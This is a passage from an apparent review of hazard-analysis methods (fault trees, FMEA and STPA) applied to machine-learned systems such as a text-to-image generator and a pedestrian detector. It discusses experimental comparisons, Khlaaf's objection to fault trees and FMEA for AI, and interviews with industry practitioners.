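The clearest experimental evidence comes from conventional software. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Average effectiveness was 12% higher with STPA than with FMEA and 21% higher than with fault trees, but STPA took an average of 22 minutes longer than FMEA. The paper reports that fault trees were the most efficient of the three, though their advantage over FMEA was not statistically significant (p = 0.292). Participants found the three methods about equally easy to understand.

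The closest comparison for a learned product is by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*. They applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image generator, which draws pictures from written descriptions. They wanted to know whether the methods would reveal social and ethical risks, such as offensive images or poor results for some groups of users. To learn about the system, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop, evaluate or manage such generators.

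| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for text and images | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries in total, but this doesn't mean that they are equally good at finding problems. The team limited the scope to keep the work manageable, so STPA covered only four of the six control actions for the training data, and FMEA covered only three of the seven steps in the artist's work. The same researcher also led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another.

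The content of the lists is more informative. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, including words used mainly by particular social groups. Only STPA revealed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Similarly, the labellers for a pedestrian detector could finish before anyone tells them to include kneeling people.

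An FMEA can find delays too if its list of steps includes handovers between teams, as the trucking company's template does for data requests. Rismani and colleagues' FMEA of the training data started at the first filter and left out such handovers. Their result therefore reflects how they drew the process as well as the method they used.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (2021) examines an emergency braking system, which is closer to the pedestrian example. It evaluates the methods with a model of technology acceptance, so it mainly assesses how applicable they are to automated vehicles. No published study appears to have checked which in-service failures of a learned component each method had predicted.

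### An objection to fault trees and FMEA

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that fault trees and FMEA are unsuitable for AI. The paper, published by the security company Trail of Bits, responds to proposals to use FMEA in AI audits. It is mainly about general-purpose models such as GPT-3, but if the argument is right, it also applies to perception components.

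Khlaaf begins with the methods' origin in hardware engineering, where engineers know what a part should do, how often it fails and how long it takes to repair. Software failures are systematic, so a failure rate does not help anyone find the design mistake that caused them. Learned models are even harder to analyse, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Khlaaf also argues that accidents can arise from interactions between parts, so the reliability of each part does not establish the safety of the system.

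The paper's summary is more sweeping than its argument. Khlaaf accepts that fault trees and FMEA have a role in setting integrity levels for control and instrumentation systems, and that FMEA can find component defects as part of a broader assessment. For that assessment, she recommends MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, and a stated operational design domain for each use. She also considers methods such as STPA or safety cases necessary for analysing interactions.

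One reply is that a fault tree doesn't need failure rates. The valet parking and rover studies used none, and their trees still led to requirements or showed where a safeguard was missing. A basic event can be a design weakness as well as a broken part, as in Siemens's deficiency trees. A fault tree also starts from a hazard of the whole system, so the complaint about analysing parts in isolation applies more to FMEA.

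Engineers can also define a failure rate for a model whose mistakes are systematic. Pai did this by treating the inputs as the source of randomness. Si's *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning* similarly ties a pedestrian detector's reliability to stated use cases. This requires a well-defined operational design domain, which Khlaaf recommends. Khlaaf describes learned models as non-deterministic, but a frozen detector is deterministic.

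Khlaaf's alternative also needs probabilities. It grades each hazard by severity and likelihood, but how to determine the likelihood is outside the paper's scope. In one example, the likelihood that a language model produces biased text is "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That hundredfold range is far too wide to set a limit on a detector's misses.

Some researchers prefer to adapt the older methods. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) uses guide words chosen specifically for perception and covers environmental effects and the ways a learned model can fail. The results then guide design and testing. The paper includes a partial analysis of a road vehicle as an example.

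Khlaaf's point about interactions still holds despite these replies. In the example of the person pushing a bicycle, the car would not brake even if the detector had a recall of 100% for people on the road. Testing the detector more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, which lies in how the tracker uses the labels. A component failure rate cannot represent this cause, although a fault tree can once somebody has thought of it.

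The point about known functions is partly right. Engineers can specify that a detector must report people 20.4 m away, but they cannot fully describe what counts as a person in an image. Analysts can list "misses a person" in an FMEA without knowing that the model misses people who are kneeling. STPA has the same limitation, since its scenarios also depend on what the analysts can imagine.

The objection to failure rates is strongest when nobody can say which inputs a model will receive, as with a general-purpose chatbot. A pedestrian detector for one city encounters a fairly stable mix of streets, weather and people, which engineers can sample. Its failure rate is therefore meaningful, but engineers still have to estimate it, and a fault tree without numbers cannot show that it is low enough.

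### What practitioners thought

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues report interviews with 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees were 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers, none with expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about 5 minutes and was followed by 10 minutes of discussion, so the interviewees gave only first impressions.

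The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. Their existing ways of assessing risk varied from project to project and often relied on free discussion. FMEA gave them an order in which to consider functions, failures, effects, causes and controls. They valued how STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose. Some also liked its four types of unsafe control action and wanted to apply them early, while the design could still change.

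The researchers had trouble applying both methods to the model itself. One said that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries, so an FMEA team would struggle to list them. Others found it hard to draw a control structure for a model or to decide where the system ended. Several asked how the methods would work for a model with no defined use. This last problem does not arise for the pedestrian detector, because its job in the car is clear.

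Ratings were also difficult to assign. One researcher said it was often impossible to tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, which would make an occurrence rating close to a guess. Ratings are also easy to get wrong. The paper itself describes the detection scale backwards, from least to most likely to detect a failure, which would give easily caught problems a higher risk priority number. The team's 2023 study has the scale the right way round.

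Many of the obstacles were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing, so both may see a long risk assessment as a delay. The people who find a risk often lack the authority to change the product. One product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" to use such methods. STPA seemed to need more preparation than FMEA because it was less familiar and required more cooperation between teams.

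The practitioners were interested in STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of its benefits. The 2023 study gives some idea of the time required, since the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage of the image generator. A company would need longer, because its engineers, lawyers and product managers would first have to agree on the control structure.
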